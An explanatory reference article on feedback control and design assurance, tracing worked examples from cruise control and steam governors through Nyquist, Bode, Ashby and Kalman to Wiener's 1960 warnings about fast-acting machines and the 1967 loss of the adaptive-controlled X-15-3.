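# Feedback Control and Correct Design in Learned Autonomous Systems

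## Two ways to make a machine behave

Feedback control and design assurance are the two general ways engineers make a machine behave as they want. In feedback control, a device or a person measures what the machine is doing, compares that with what it should be doing, and uses the difference to choose the next action. In design assurance, the builders establish before anyone uses the machine that they designed and built it correctly, so it should behave acceptably without later correction. A thermostat relies on feedback, while a bridge relies on design assurance. Most machines combine the two, and the combination has become harder to get right as cars, aircraft and software agents have come to include parts whose behaviour is learned from data.

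### A car on a hill

Cruise control shows in a few lines of arithmetic what feedback buys. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, takes a car that should hold 65 mph. On the flat, each degree of throttle is worth 10 mph. A 1% grade costs 5 mph, the same as closing the throttle by half a degree. Leave aside the time the car takes to speed up or slow down, and the speed it settles at is

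speed = 10 × (throttle − 0.5 × grade)

with the throttle in degrees and the grade in percent.

Suppose the designer computes the throttle setting in advance. Dividing 65 by 10 gives 6.5, so the designer fixes the throttle at 6.5 degrees. On a level road the car does exactly 65 mph. On a 1% climb it slows to 60 mph and stays there for the rest of the hill, because the car's speed doesn't affect the throttle.

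Now put the speedometer in the loop. The textbook's rule opens the throttle 10 degrees for every mph by which the car falls short of the target. Substituting that rule into the equation gives

speed = (100 × target − 5 × grade) / 101

and the hill that cost 5 mph now costs about 0.05, a hundred and one times less.

| Situation | Throttle fixed at 6.5 degrees | Speedometer in the loop |
|---|---|---|
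| Level road | 65.0 mph | 64.36 mph |
| 1% climb | 60.0 mph | 64.31 mph |
| 2% climb | 55.0 mph | 64.26 mph |
| Level road, engine a tenth weaker | 58.5 mph | 64.29 mph |

The bottom row is not in the textbook but follows from its equations, and it is arguably the most impressive of the four. A designer who fixes the throttle in advance has to know the engine, but one who builds a feedback loop mostly doesn't. The loop doesn't measure the slope either, yet on the 1% climb it opens the throttle about half a degree further, which is very nearly what the hill requires.

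On a flat road with a healthy engine, though, the fixed throttle does better. This simple loop opens the throttle only when the speed is short, so it needs a small permanent shortfall to keep the engine pulling. (Asking for 65.65 mph cures it.)

Control engineers call the thing being controlled the plant, which here is the car, including its engine and throttle. The controller chooses the actions on the plant and can be a circuit, a program or a person. Control is open loop when those actions do not depend on measurements of their results, as with the fixed throttle, and closed loop when they do. The error signal is the difference between the speed the driver wants and the speed the speedometer shows. The loop gain is the controller's 10 degrees per mph multiplied by the plant's 10 mph per degree, or 100, and it measures how strongly the loop counteracts a deviation in one pass around it.

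Increasing the gain of a feedback loop reduces error up to a point, beyond which the loop becomes unstable. For example, a public-address system squeals when it is turned up too far because sound from the speaker enters the microphone, passes through the amplifier and comes out of the speaker again, louder each time. The mathematical theory of how much gain a loop can tolerate, and how delay affects the loop, took shape between 1868 and 1960.

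### What a loop needs

A feedback loop works only if it has a target, a measurement that reflects the target, enough authority to act, enough time, and a known direction of effect. These five conditions are this reference's own summary of control theory, not a standard list. Each is easiest to see in systems that lack it.

A feedback controller can be given the wrong target. Pearson's textbook repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory whose supervisor told him to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. On an inspection, the supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the man holding the thermometer under the cold tap. They got out just before the explosion. The textbook concludes that automatic control is sometimes better than manual, but the fault seems to lie more in the instruction, which should have specified the temperature of the batch rather than the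 thermometer reading. A target should also specify which errors are acceptable. Litoiu, Shaw and colleagues (2017), in *What Can Control Theory Teach Us About Assurances in Self-Adaptive Software Systems?*, distinguish a cooking pot that should stay at 75°C, where a little on either side is fine, from one that should come close to boiling but never boil. A controller that allows small errors in both directions will sometimes boil the second pot.

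A measurement can be accurate and still be of the wrong thing. A thermostat beside a fireplace holds the living room at 68°F while someone in the study shivers. This happened to one of the textbook's authors after a kitchen renovation put new ovens on the other side of the wall from his thermostat. Now he freezes in his study when dinner is baking on a cold day.

Authority means having an action that is strong enough and of the right kind. A furnace has to produce more heat than the house loses on the coldest day of the year. If it can't, the thermostat will keep the furnace running all night without the house reaching the set temperature. Litoiu and colleagues point out that old cruise controls worked only the accelerator, so they could speed the car up but not slow it down. On a steep descent, the car went faster than its set speed even though the speedometer was accurate.

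Feedback can fail when corrections take effect too slowly. In an old hotel with long pipes, a guest finds the shower cold and turns the tap towards hot. Nothing changes at first, so the guest turns it further, and half a minute later the water scalds. Each correction was in the right direction and would have been reasonable if it had worked at once. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on accident analysis list four types of unsafe control action, including a potentially safe command that comes too early or too late. Looking ahead helps where it is possible. The textbook compares driving on simple feedback alone to driving in fog so thick that the driver sees only the road immediately in front of the car.

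For complicated software, where it is often impractical to work out exactly what each adjustment does, Litoiu and colleagues argue that knowing whether an adjustment raises or lowers the measured quantity matters more than knowing by how much. Reversing a trailer shows why direction matters. Turning the wheel left swings the trailer right, so a beginner who steers towards where the trailer should go makes the error bigger, then steers harder in response.

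Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book on system safety, gives four conditions instead: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to observe it, and have a model of it. Time is not among the four, although Leveson discusses it immediately afterwards, listing actuators that respond late, processes that react slowly and sensors that report only at intervals. The more serious difference is that Leveson requires a model of the system, while the fifth condition here requires only knowing the direction of an effect. That is about the least model a controller can work with, and it is enough for a throttle. It was not enough for the Mars Polar Lander, whose software misread sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had reached the surface and shut down the descent engines. The software was wrong about the spacecraft's state, not about the direction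 of effect. For anything more complicated than a throttle, the fifth condition should therefore probably require a fuller model, closer to Leveson's, than its wording suggests.

### Where correction comes too late

Feedback comes too late to correct some failures. By the time a sensor detects that the main girder of a bridge has given way, no useful action is left. Inspectors can use a slower feedback loop by watching cracks for decades, but this depends on the bridge standing in the meantime. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) notes that, for algorithms that use learned predictions, information arriving late can support retraining but cannot repair an irreversible action.

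The first seconds of a rocket's flight are a similar case. In the space shuttle's solid boosters, pressure at ignition opened a tiny gap in a joint, and an O-ring had to seal it. If the ring failed, no onboard controller could close the gap. In 1986 hot gas escaped through such a joint, and the shuttle *Challenger* was lost with its crew. *Engineering a Safer World* treats the loss as a failure of the design to enforce the constraint that propellant gas stay inside the booster.

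Such machines need design assurance, which is justified confidence, reached before use, that the builders designed and built the system to behave acceptably. A specification defines "acceptably" by stating explicitly what the system must and must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. The confidence comes from calculation, tests, inspection of the work, and, in some industries, a written argument called a safety case. Chemical engineers rely on this kind of protection when they choose a vessel's design pressure or build a wall around a tank to hold back spills whether or not anyone detects them.

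The weakness of assurance is that it depends on every assumption behind it. The fixed throttle was correct for a level road and an engine that added 10 mph per degree of throttle, but on the first gentle hill the speed was off by 5 mph. The specification itself can also be wrong. *Engineering a Safer World* separates reliability from safety for this reason. Pilots may reliably follow a landing procedure at an airport where it is unsafe, and checking that they followed it will not reveal the danger.

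Design assurance, which gives people reason to trust a machine, is easy to confuse with open-loop control, which is a way of running one. Closed-loop machines need design assurance too.

### Designing the loop itself

In practice engineers use both, often in the same device. Power station operators know roughly how electricity demand rises and falls over a day, so they can feed the forecast to the boiler's controller to raise steam before the demand arrives, and use feedback to correct for whatever the forecast missed. *Challenger* also had a feedback loop, which ran from one flight to the next. Engineers had data from earlier launches on gas blowing past the O-rings and eroding them, and some had raised concerns about cold weather, but the people deciding whether to launch did not act properly on this feedback.

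A feedback loop is itself a design, which can be right or wrong. Suppose the specification for the cruise control says that at a setting of 65 mph the car must stay within 1 mph of it on any grade up to 6%. An engineer can check this on paper before anyone builds the car. On a climb, the car falls short of the set speed by (65 + 5 × grade) / 101 mph, which is 0.94 mph at 6%, so the design passes. But the calculation assumes that the speedometer is accurate, that the throttle can open to 9.4 degrees, and that the engine is as strong as the designer thought. If the engine is a tenth weaker, the shortfall rises to just over 1 mph. The loop is far less sensitive to errors in its assumptions than the fixed throttle was, but it still depends on them.

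Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls what the designer has to show here a design obligation. In *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems*, Shaw (2025) compares it to a proof by induction, where the prover has to show that a property holds for an initial case and that each case carries it to the next. The proof fails if either part is missing. Similarly, a designer can draw a complete feedback loop that doesn't control anything. Someone designing a system to hold a quantity at a reference value should show that it is controllable (the value is achievable), stable (the control actions do move the system to that value) and robust (it remains stable under outside disturbances). These requirements involve more specific questions, which the cruise control can illustrate.

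| What the designer must establish, after Shaw | An answer for the cruise control |
|---|---|
| Which properties are important to control | Road speed |
| How to determine the reference level | The driver sets it; the designer decides whether it is a target or a ceiling |
| How well the measurement estimates the real state, and what proxy would do instead | The speedometer, accurate to a fraction of 1 mph |
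| Which operations on the plant are available, and whether they are enough to keep control | The throttle only, so not on a steep descent |
| How the controller determines a correction, and what the correction does | 10 degrees of throttle per mph of shortfall; 10 mph per degree |
| Which disturbances are possible, and whether the inputs can compensate | Hills; half a degree of throttle offsets each 1% of grade |

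The questions leave out time, which is odd because stability depends so much on it. Time matters even more for Shaw's own subject, adaptive software, which adjusts its own operation as conditions change. A thermostat only has to flip a switch, but an adaptive program may have to carry out a sequence of changes, and Litoiu and colleagues describe such sequences as having long lags and uncertain consequences.

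Classical control theory can meet the obligations completely, but Shaw concedes that it does so only for simple relations. The full analysis isn't feasible for richer software, so designers should instead have to answer a set of questions. Shaw complains that they skip these questions because the usual notations and methods leave them out. Muller, Pezze and Shaw had already argued in *Visibility of Control in Adaptive Systems* (2008) that the feedback loop should be explicit in the design. Shaw's 2025 paper is a position paper and reports no test of whether designers who answer the questions build better systems. Still, designers would have caught the flaws in the hotel shower, the old cruise control and the thermostat by the fire by asking one obvious question about each.

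All of this assumes that someone can say what each part does. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules its designers wrote. This complicates feedback control because the component's actions help determine its next inputs. As *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026) points out, a small error on the training data is therefore generally not enough to guarantee good behaviour in the loop. Design assurance is also harder, because reviewers have no written rules to compare with the specification, and for a task such as recognising a pedestrian, nobody has written a complete specification either.

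## What feedback theory established, 1868 to 1960

By 1868 England had more than 75,000 steam-engine governors, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, but nobody had published a theoretical study of them. A governor holds an engine's speed nearly constant. In James Watt's version, arms on a spinning shaft swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. Tightening the governor's control made the speed steadier up to a point, but beyond that the machine began to shake, and feedback theory started with explaining this shaking.

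### Governors that danced

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), began by separating two kinds of regulator. Watt's is what he called a moderator, in which the correcting force is proportional to the error in speed. If the driving power P exceeds the resistance R, the shaft settles at

speed = V + (P − R) / F

where V is the normal speed and F is the correcting force per unit of error. A bigger F shrinks the error but never removes it, which is why a simple cruise control runs slightly slow. In a true governor the correction keeps building for as long as the speed is wrong, so the machine can settle only at exactly V. Control engineers now call this integral action.

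The engineer Fleeming Jenkin built a governor of this second kind to steady a spinning coil used in determining the ohm, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*. Increasing its strength made it correct the speed faster, but beyond a certain point the governor oscillated and the main shaft jerked.

Maxwell pointed out that a disturbance can grow steadily, die away steadily, or oscillate with swings that either grow or shrink. Inventors tended to think only about the motion they had designed for, and so overlooked the oscillations. For Jenkin's governor he found the exact condition under which every disturbance dies away:

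(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the machine, B the inertia of the governor's moving piece, Y the friction on that piece, and G how hard the piece brakes the machine. If M, B, F and Y are all 1, the governor is stable for any G below 2. Halving the friction lowers that limit to 0.75, and with no friction the governor is not stable at any braking strength. The remedy was to add friction by hanging the governor's weight in a thick liquid, though an instrument maker would naturally try to remove it.

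Maxwell could not find a general criterion for stability. One governor, which engineers had already built and were using, combined Jenkin's design with one by William Thomson and led to a fifth-degree equation. Maxwell found two necessary conditions for the governor's stability but could not show that they were sufficient. Edward Routh found the general criterion in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895.

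### Throwing gain away

In the 1920s, long telephone lines needed many amplifiers in a row, and the vacuum tubes in them drifted and distorted the signal. Harold Black, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, first tried to develop a tube that would not distort. He and his colleague Mervin Kelly failed, according to *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, an interview on the engineering-history site ETHW. In 1927 Black invented an amplifier that could work with imperfect tubes.

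Let A be the amplifier's own gain and β the fraction of the output that a second circuit sends back to be subtracted from the input. For an input x and output y,

y = A × (x − βy)

Collecting the terms in y gives y × (1 + Aβ) = Ax, so the gain with feedback is

y / x = A / (1 + Aβ)

The product Aβ is the loop gain. (Black (1934) set out the theory in *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers*, where he wrote the same formula as μ/(1 − μβ), with the subtraction included in the sign of β.) If A = 100,000 and β = 0.01, the loop gain is 1,000.

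| Change | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|
| None | 99.90 |
| A halves, to 50,000 | 99.80 |
| β rises by a tenth, to 0.011 | 90.83 |

With a loop gain Aβ of 1,000, halving the amplifier's gain A lowers the overall gain by about 0.1%, while a 10% increase in the feedback fraction β lowers it by about 9%. For small changes, the loop divides a fractional change in A by 1 + Aβ, here 1,001. It multiplies a fractional change in β by Aβ/(1 + Aβ), here 0.999, and reverses its sign. When the loop gain is large, the overall gain is very nearly 1/β and depends very little on A.

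Feedback stabilizes an amplifier's gain but also reduces it. Black therefore built amplifiers with 40 decibels more gain than they needed, a ten-thousandfold excess in power, and used feedback to remove the excess. When the tubes' supply rose from 240 to 260 volts, the gain changed by less than 0.01 decibels, against about 0.7 for a conventional amplifier of similar size. These changes add up when amplifiers are connected in series, and Bell's field trial at Morristown, New Jersey, connected seventy of Black's. The same voltage rise across seventy conventional amplifiers would have increased the line's gain by 49 decibels, roughly an 80,000-fold change in power. With Black's amplifiers, the power would have changed by less than a fifth.

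In the cruise control, the speedometer corresponds to β. Suppose it reads 10 percent high. The loop that kept the car at 64.29 mph with a weakened engine now holds it at 58.6 mph, while the dial shows 64.4. Multiplying the loop gain by ten raises the speed only to 59.0 mph, and no gain can raise it above 59.1. Feedback compensates for a poorly understood plant, but it drives the reading toward the target whether or not the reading is accurate. The error signal stays as small as before, so it does not reveal the fault. The driver would need an independent check, such as timing the car between mileposts with a stopwatch.

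### Why amplifiers sang

Engineers said an amplifier "sang" when it oscillated by itself. Black at first suspected that it would sing whenever a signal came back around the loop in step with the original and at least as strong. His experiments suggested that singing depended on something more, and he took the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist.

A feedback loop can be stable even when each trip round it multiplies a signal by a factor r that is bigger than 1 in size. Engineers had working circuits in which r was about −100, although the sum of the trips, 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, grows without limit for such values. Nyquist explained in *Regeneration Theory* (1932) that this sum ignores how the signal builds up over time. If a loop's response fades at rate a without feedback, and feedback of strength B reverses the signal, successive trips arrive spread out in time and alternate in sign.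 Their total fades as e^(−(a+B)t), so more feedback makes it fade faster. Without the reversal, the total follows e^((B−a)t), which grows without limit once B exceeds a.

Nyquist's general rule for stability uses a graph. To draw it, an engineer cuts the loop, feeds in a pure tone, and records how strong the tone is when it comes back and how far its phase has shifted. The engineer plots that result as a point, repeats the test for every frequency from zero upwards, and adds the curve's mirror image. A signal that returns exactly as it left would sit at the point 1. The loop will be stable if the curve does not go round that point. Modern textbooks reverse a sign and use −1 instead. Nyquist's proof covers only circuits that are stable while the loop is cut.

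Engineers can use the Nyquist criterion without knowing the plant's equations. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Nyquist criterion* points out that they can get the frequency-response curve from an experiment. This was arguably as valuable as the theorem, because it let engineers check whether a feedback loop would be stable before closing it, even around a device they couldn't model.

Nyquist also described loops that are stable at low gain, unstable at higher gain, and stable again at still higher gain. Lowering the gain can therefore make such a loop unstable, and an amplifier of this type could start to oscillate because a weakened tube had reduced the gain.

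### Corrections that arrive late

Suppose a fault grows by itself, at a rate a times its current size x. A controller pushes back with strength k, but its correction reflects the size the fault had some time τ earlier:

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ)

The correction has to outweigh the growth, so k must be larger than a. But a strong correction based on old information does harm. While the fault changes slowly, its earlier size is roughly x − τx′, and putting that into the equation gives

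(1 − kτ) x′ = (a − k) x

For the fault to shrink, k must exceed a, and kτ must be below 1. Both are possible only if aτ < 1.

This shortcut underestimates the largest k that works, but the exact analysis gives the same limit on aτ. At the edge of stability, the fault oscillates at some frequency ω with constant amplitude, which requires k cos(ωτ) = a and k sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ). For angles between zero and 90 degrees, the left side is always greater than 1, so the equation has a solution only when aτ is less than 1. When aτ is 1 or more, no value of k works.

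Take a fault that grows at 10% a minute and so doubles about every seven minutes.

| Delay | Values of k that work, per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.10 to 1.51 |
| 5 minutes | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| 9 minutes | 0.100 to 0.117 |
| 10 minutes or more | None |

Feedback can stop a growing fault only if the total delay, from the measurement to the moment the action takes effect, is shorter than about 1.44 times the fault's doubling time. When this limit is ten minutes, almost any sensible setting works with a delay of one minute. With a delay of nine minutes, the designer has to know the growth rate to within a few percent, although feedback was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Beyond ten minutes, weak corrections leave the fault growing and strong ones turn it into growing swings.

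The limit applies to a controller that reacts only in proportion to what it measured. A controller that predicts how large the fault will be when the correction takes effect can, in theory, cope with longer delays, but its corrections are only as good as its model of the plant.

### Paying for suppression elsewhere

Even a stable loop with an accurate sensor does not reduce every disturbance. Write L for the loop gain at a given frequency ω. Feedback multiplies a disturbance at that frequency by the size of

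S = 1 / (1 + L)

which engineers call the sensitivity. A value of 0.1 means that feedback cuts the disturbance to a tenth, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. L has a phase as well as a size, so 1 + L can be smaller than 1, and then feedback makes things worse.

Hendrik Bode, another Bell Labs engineer, showed that this has to happen somewhere. For a stable loop in which neither plant nor controller is unstable by itself, and in which the loop gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies (at least as the square of the frequency),

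∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place raises the surface in another.

Suppose a designer wants errors cut to a tenth over a band 10 radians per second wide. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.3, so an area of 23 must be offset by amplification at other frequencies. If the designer can spread this evenly over a band 100 wide, feedback amplifies disturbances there by 26%, which may well be tolerable. If the band is only 20 wide, disturbances there more than triple. The integral runs to infinity, so in principle the designer can make the amplification as small as desired by spreading it over a wide enough band. But real sensors, motors and valves respond over a limited range, which limits how widely the amplification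 can be spread and makes it noticeable.

If the plant is unstable without feedback, the amplification must be greater, because the right-hand side equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the plant's unstable motions instead of zero. One unstable motion growing at a rate of 2 per second raises the amplification over the same 20-wide band from a factor of 3.2 to 4.3.

Black had seen something similar while working on his amplifiers. When they oscillated, they usually did so at frequencies outside the range that carried telephone calls, so he had to control the phase far above and below that range. A designer who tests a feedback loop only against the disturbances it was built to suppress will tend to miss the ones it amplifies.

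### Having enough responses

Bode's result applies to linear systems, whose response to two disturbances together is the sum of their responses to each. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a limit that doesn't depend on linearity. He presented it as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the cell where the row and column meet.

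Suppose the table has nine rows and three columns and no outcome appears twice in a column, so that different disturbances met with the same response always end differently. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator has to switch columns with every new row. After three rows the columns have run out, and the fourth row forces a second outcome. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least three different outcomes. Measured in logarithms, such as bits,

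variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. He stressed that it does not depend on experiment and that no invention can overturn it, because it is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a table.

One of his exercises applies it to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers bring him reports, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. He can also dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, so better intelligence alone wouldn't be enough.

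The exercise counts every difference in enemy movement as one that matters, but many won't. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting another term from the right-hand side, for variety that the situation absorbs without the regulator acting. His examples of protection range from the tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blows nearly harmless, to the fencer, who wears no armour and has to parry each thrust. This is close to the distinction between design assurance and feedback, and the formula puts both on one scale, so feedback doesn't have to handle any variety that the design absorbs.

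A regulator needs the right responses as well as enough of them, since the general could send plenty of orders that were all wrong. In the game, the regulator also has to move before the outcome starts to form, as a mouse does when it reaches its hole before an approaching cat can claw it. Where the regulator can't act that early, Ashby suggested sending it the information faster, as nerves do when they develop a myelin sheath. If that isn't possible either, regulation will be imperfect, and the designer can only make it as good as the circumstances allow.

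### Dangers that never reach the sensor

A sensor can miss what matters, like the thermostat by the fire. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Rudolf Kalman made this precise by describing a plant through its state, the smallest set of numbers needed to predict its future behaviour. A state is controllable if some sequence of actions can bring it to the desired value, which Kalman took as zero, in a finite time. A plant is observable if its operators can work out its state from measurements over time. In *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (1963), Gilbert explained that inputs cannot influence an uncontrollable part of the system, and that an unobservable part does not show up in the output.

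Suppose a machine has two parallel cooling channels, one pump and one thermometer, placed where the two streams mix. If a channel runs hot, bubbles form and slow its flow, which pushes coolant into the other channel, so the hot one gets hotter and the cool one cooler. Let m be the average temperature, measured from normal, and d the amount by which each channel differs from the average. With time in minutes and the pump's effect written as u,

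m′ = −m + u

d′ = 0.1 d

thermometer reading = m

Start with one channel a degree too hot and the other a degree too cool.

| Minutes | Hot channel | Cool channel | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | +2.7 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 20 | +7.4 | −7.4 | 0 |
| 30 | +20.1 | −20.1 | 0 |

The thermometer is accurate throughout, but the error signal is zero, so the controller does nothing until something breaks. The difference between the channels is also uncontrollable, because the pump acts on both equally. A second thermometer would let the operators see this difference grow, but they would need a valve on each channel to stop it.

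Gilbert called such cases hidden instabilities and blamed them for many faulty stability analyses. Engineers usually described a plant by its transfer function, which gives the output that each input produces. A transfer function covers only the part of the plant that is both controllable and observable, and the curve measured for Nyquist's rule also leaves out the rest. An engineer who tested the cooling system from pump to thermometer would see nothing wrong in the curve. The rule assumes that the plant is stable with the loop cut, and the measurement would not reveal that this plant is unstable.

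Kalman identified two more ways to lose control. The first can occur when a computer measures and acts at fixed intervals. If the interval matches the period of an undamped oscillation in the plant, a push held constant over the interval helps the swing for half the cycle and opposes it for the other half, so it has no net effect. The second can occur when actuators have limited strength, because the controller can then bring an unstable plant back only from a limited range of states. If a fault grows by 10% a minute and the strongest correction removes one unit a minute, the controller can recover only if the fault is smaller than ten units.

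### What engineers trusted by 1960

An engineer who knew these results had good reason to think that a rough model plus feedback was enough, provided that the sensor, the actuator and the timing were sound. Black had written that, in his experience, amplifiers with the right phase relations were perfectly reliable. Introductory courses still teach that feedback can stabilise an unstable plant, reduce the effect of disturbances, and make the whole system less sensitive to changes in the plant (Bitmead, 2025, *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*).

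The proviso required a sensor that was accurate and placed where the dangerous states would show. Timing depended on how fast the fault grew, which a very rough model might not predict. Much of the theory also held only for linear plants. Kalman (1963) wrote that nothing was known about the relation between a nonlinear plant and its input-output description.

The textbook recipe for control design is to build a linear model, apply the design tools, install the controller, adjust it and walk away. Bitmead thinks that, beyond simple examples, this usually fails at the first step. He opens with a remark by the control theorist Karl Åström: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given." Somebody has to choose where the sensors and actuators go, and in the cooling system that choice determined the outcome before anyone picked a loop gain.

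In the 1950s, control engineers worked on controllers that adjusted their own settings, because some of the systems being controlled, including aircraft, changed too much for any fixed setting to suit. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might act too fast for people to correct them.

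## Controllers that adjust themselves, 1950s to 1980s

When a controller adjusts itself, its designer no longer knows exactly what its settings are at any given moment. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) explained why he expected such machines to be dangerous as well as useful.

### Power without information

Wiener used a checkers program as a counterexample to the belief, common at the time, that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in. Many people had concluded from this belief that the makers could always step in and change what the machine did. The program scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors the programmer had chosen, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time it stopped playing and reset the weights to those that would have best fitted the wins in its earlier games. After 10 to 20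 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but he worried that they might understand it only after the machine had finished. Similarly, a car may already have hit a wall by the time its driver reacts and tries to stop.

People who intervene to stop a machine are acting as feedback controllers, so they need timely information about what it is doing as well as a working switch. An operator without that information is like a patient with locomotor ataxia, a condition Wiener compared with paralysis. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient still cannot stand up because the brain does not receive information about the body's position.

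Feedback can arrive too late even when the machine is slow. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months late that he should have stopped production. A person can follow the bottle-making, but news about sales takes too long to reach the owner, and that time also counts toward the limit on feedback delay.

Wiener concluded that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot get the data to intervene before it finishes, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it." He worried in particular about machines that would learn to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could follow a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

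The argument is persuasive, but it covers only a machine's purpose, and a machine can have the right purpose and still fail to achieve it. Nobody disputed the purpose of the adaptive flight controllers of the 1960s, which was to make an aircraft handle the same way at every altitude and speed.

### A rule for changing a setting

In thick air, a small movement of an aircraft's control surfaces turns it sharply, and in thin air the same movement hardly turns it at all. Suppose the pilot asks for a turning rate r, the controller moves the surfaces by θ × r, and the aircraft turns at a rate

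y = b × θ × r

where b is how effective the surfaces are. The right setting is θ = 1/b, but b changes during the flight and the controller can't measure it.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a simple way round this, the MIT rule. Let e be the difference between the actual turning rate and the desired one. The rule moves θ in whichever direction makes e² smaller:

dθ/dt = −γ × e × ∂e/∂θ

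The constant γ sets how fast the controller adapts. Here e = (bθ − 1) × r, so ∂e/∂θ = b × r. The controller doesn't know the size of b, but as long as b is positive the designer can fold it into γ, which leaves

dθ/dt = −γ × e × r = −γ × r² × (bθ − 1)

and θ settles at 1/b. The only thing the designer had to know about b was its sign, which is the known direction of effect that any feedback loop needs.

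Because of the r², a command twice as big makes θ change four times as fast. This does no harm if the aircraft responds instantly. Suppose instead that both the aircraft and the desired response go through two lags of one second each. For a steady command, an error in θ then grows or fades at rates s that satisfy

s³ + 2s² + s + γbr² = 0

and Routh's criterion says that the error dies away only if γbr² is below 2. If γb is 0.1, a command of 4 degrees per second gives 1.6, and the controller settles. A command of 5 gives 2.5, and θ swings more and more widely.

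The stability of a linear loop with fixed settings does not depend on the size of the command. An adaptive loop is nonlinear even when the plant it controls is linear, so its stability can depend on command size. A test pilot who tried only gentle commands would have missed this instability.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft dropped from under the wing of a B-52 bomber. Three were built, and they made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, reaching altitudes of up to 354,200 feet and speeds of up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Only the third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

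Instead of using the MIT rule, the MH-96 kept its gain as high as it could, which meant operating close to instability. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes a controller that measured its own output in the frequency range where its designers expected instability to appear, around half a cycle per second in the paper's reconstruction. If the oscillation there was stronger than a set threshold, the controller lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised it. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, and the difference was clearest during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

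On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the sequence of events to the second. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported that his computer and instrument warning lights were on, and later that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the nose began to drift to the right. Ground control told him he was a little high "but real good shape", and 36 seconds later he reported he was in a spin.

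The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second, their maximum rate. After another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up. Adams died, and according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the accelerations had already incapacitated him.

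The beginning and end of this sequence are little disputed. Barshi and colleagues blame the electrical fault on equipment that had not been environmentally tested, because management did not require such testing for experiments that were not critical to flight. They attribute the break-up to the loads from the MH-96's oscillation, and NASA's popular account of the flight also says that the adaptive system started the oscillation. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Its rule for adjusting the gain would tend to take it there, since in very thin air the surfaces have little effect and even a high gain produces no oscillation to detect. The air then thickens quickly in a dive. A surface already moving at its maximum speed also follows its commands late, which makes the loop less stable.

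Accounts differ on how the aircraft came to be flying sideways. The original investigators speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected his flying during the boost or the experimental manoeuvres. They put more weight on his unreliable controls and on a two-mode attitude indicator, which he seems to have read as if it were in its other mode.

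Dydek and colleagues offer a rival explanation. They simulated the flight on the assumption that the electrical fault had made the right-hand control surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, spun, and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had, but it did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues wrote that they worked from the radio transcript because there was no recorded flight data from the crash. However, Barshi and colleagues plot telemetry from the flight, including the MH-96's gains, and do not list any such loss of effectiveness among the causes. The simulation shows that an 80% loss could produce a similar crash, but it does not establish that the loss occurred.

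They also designed a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same simulated failure, and concluded that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe. That conclusion is much too broad, because the simulation tested the controller on a loss of control effectiveness, and the controller's equations already include a term for that kind of failure.

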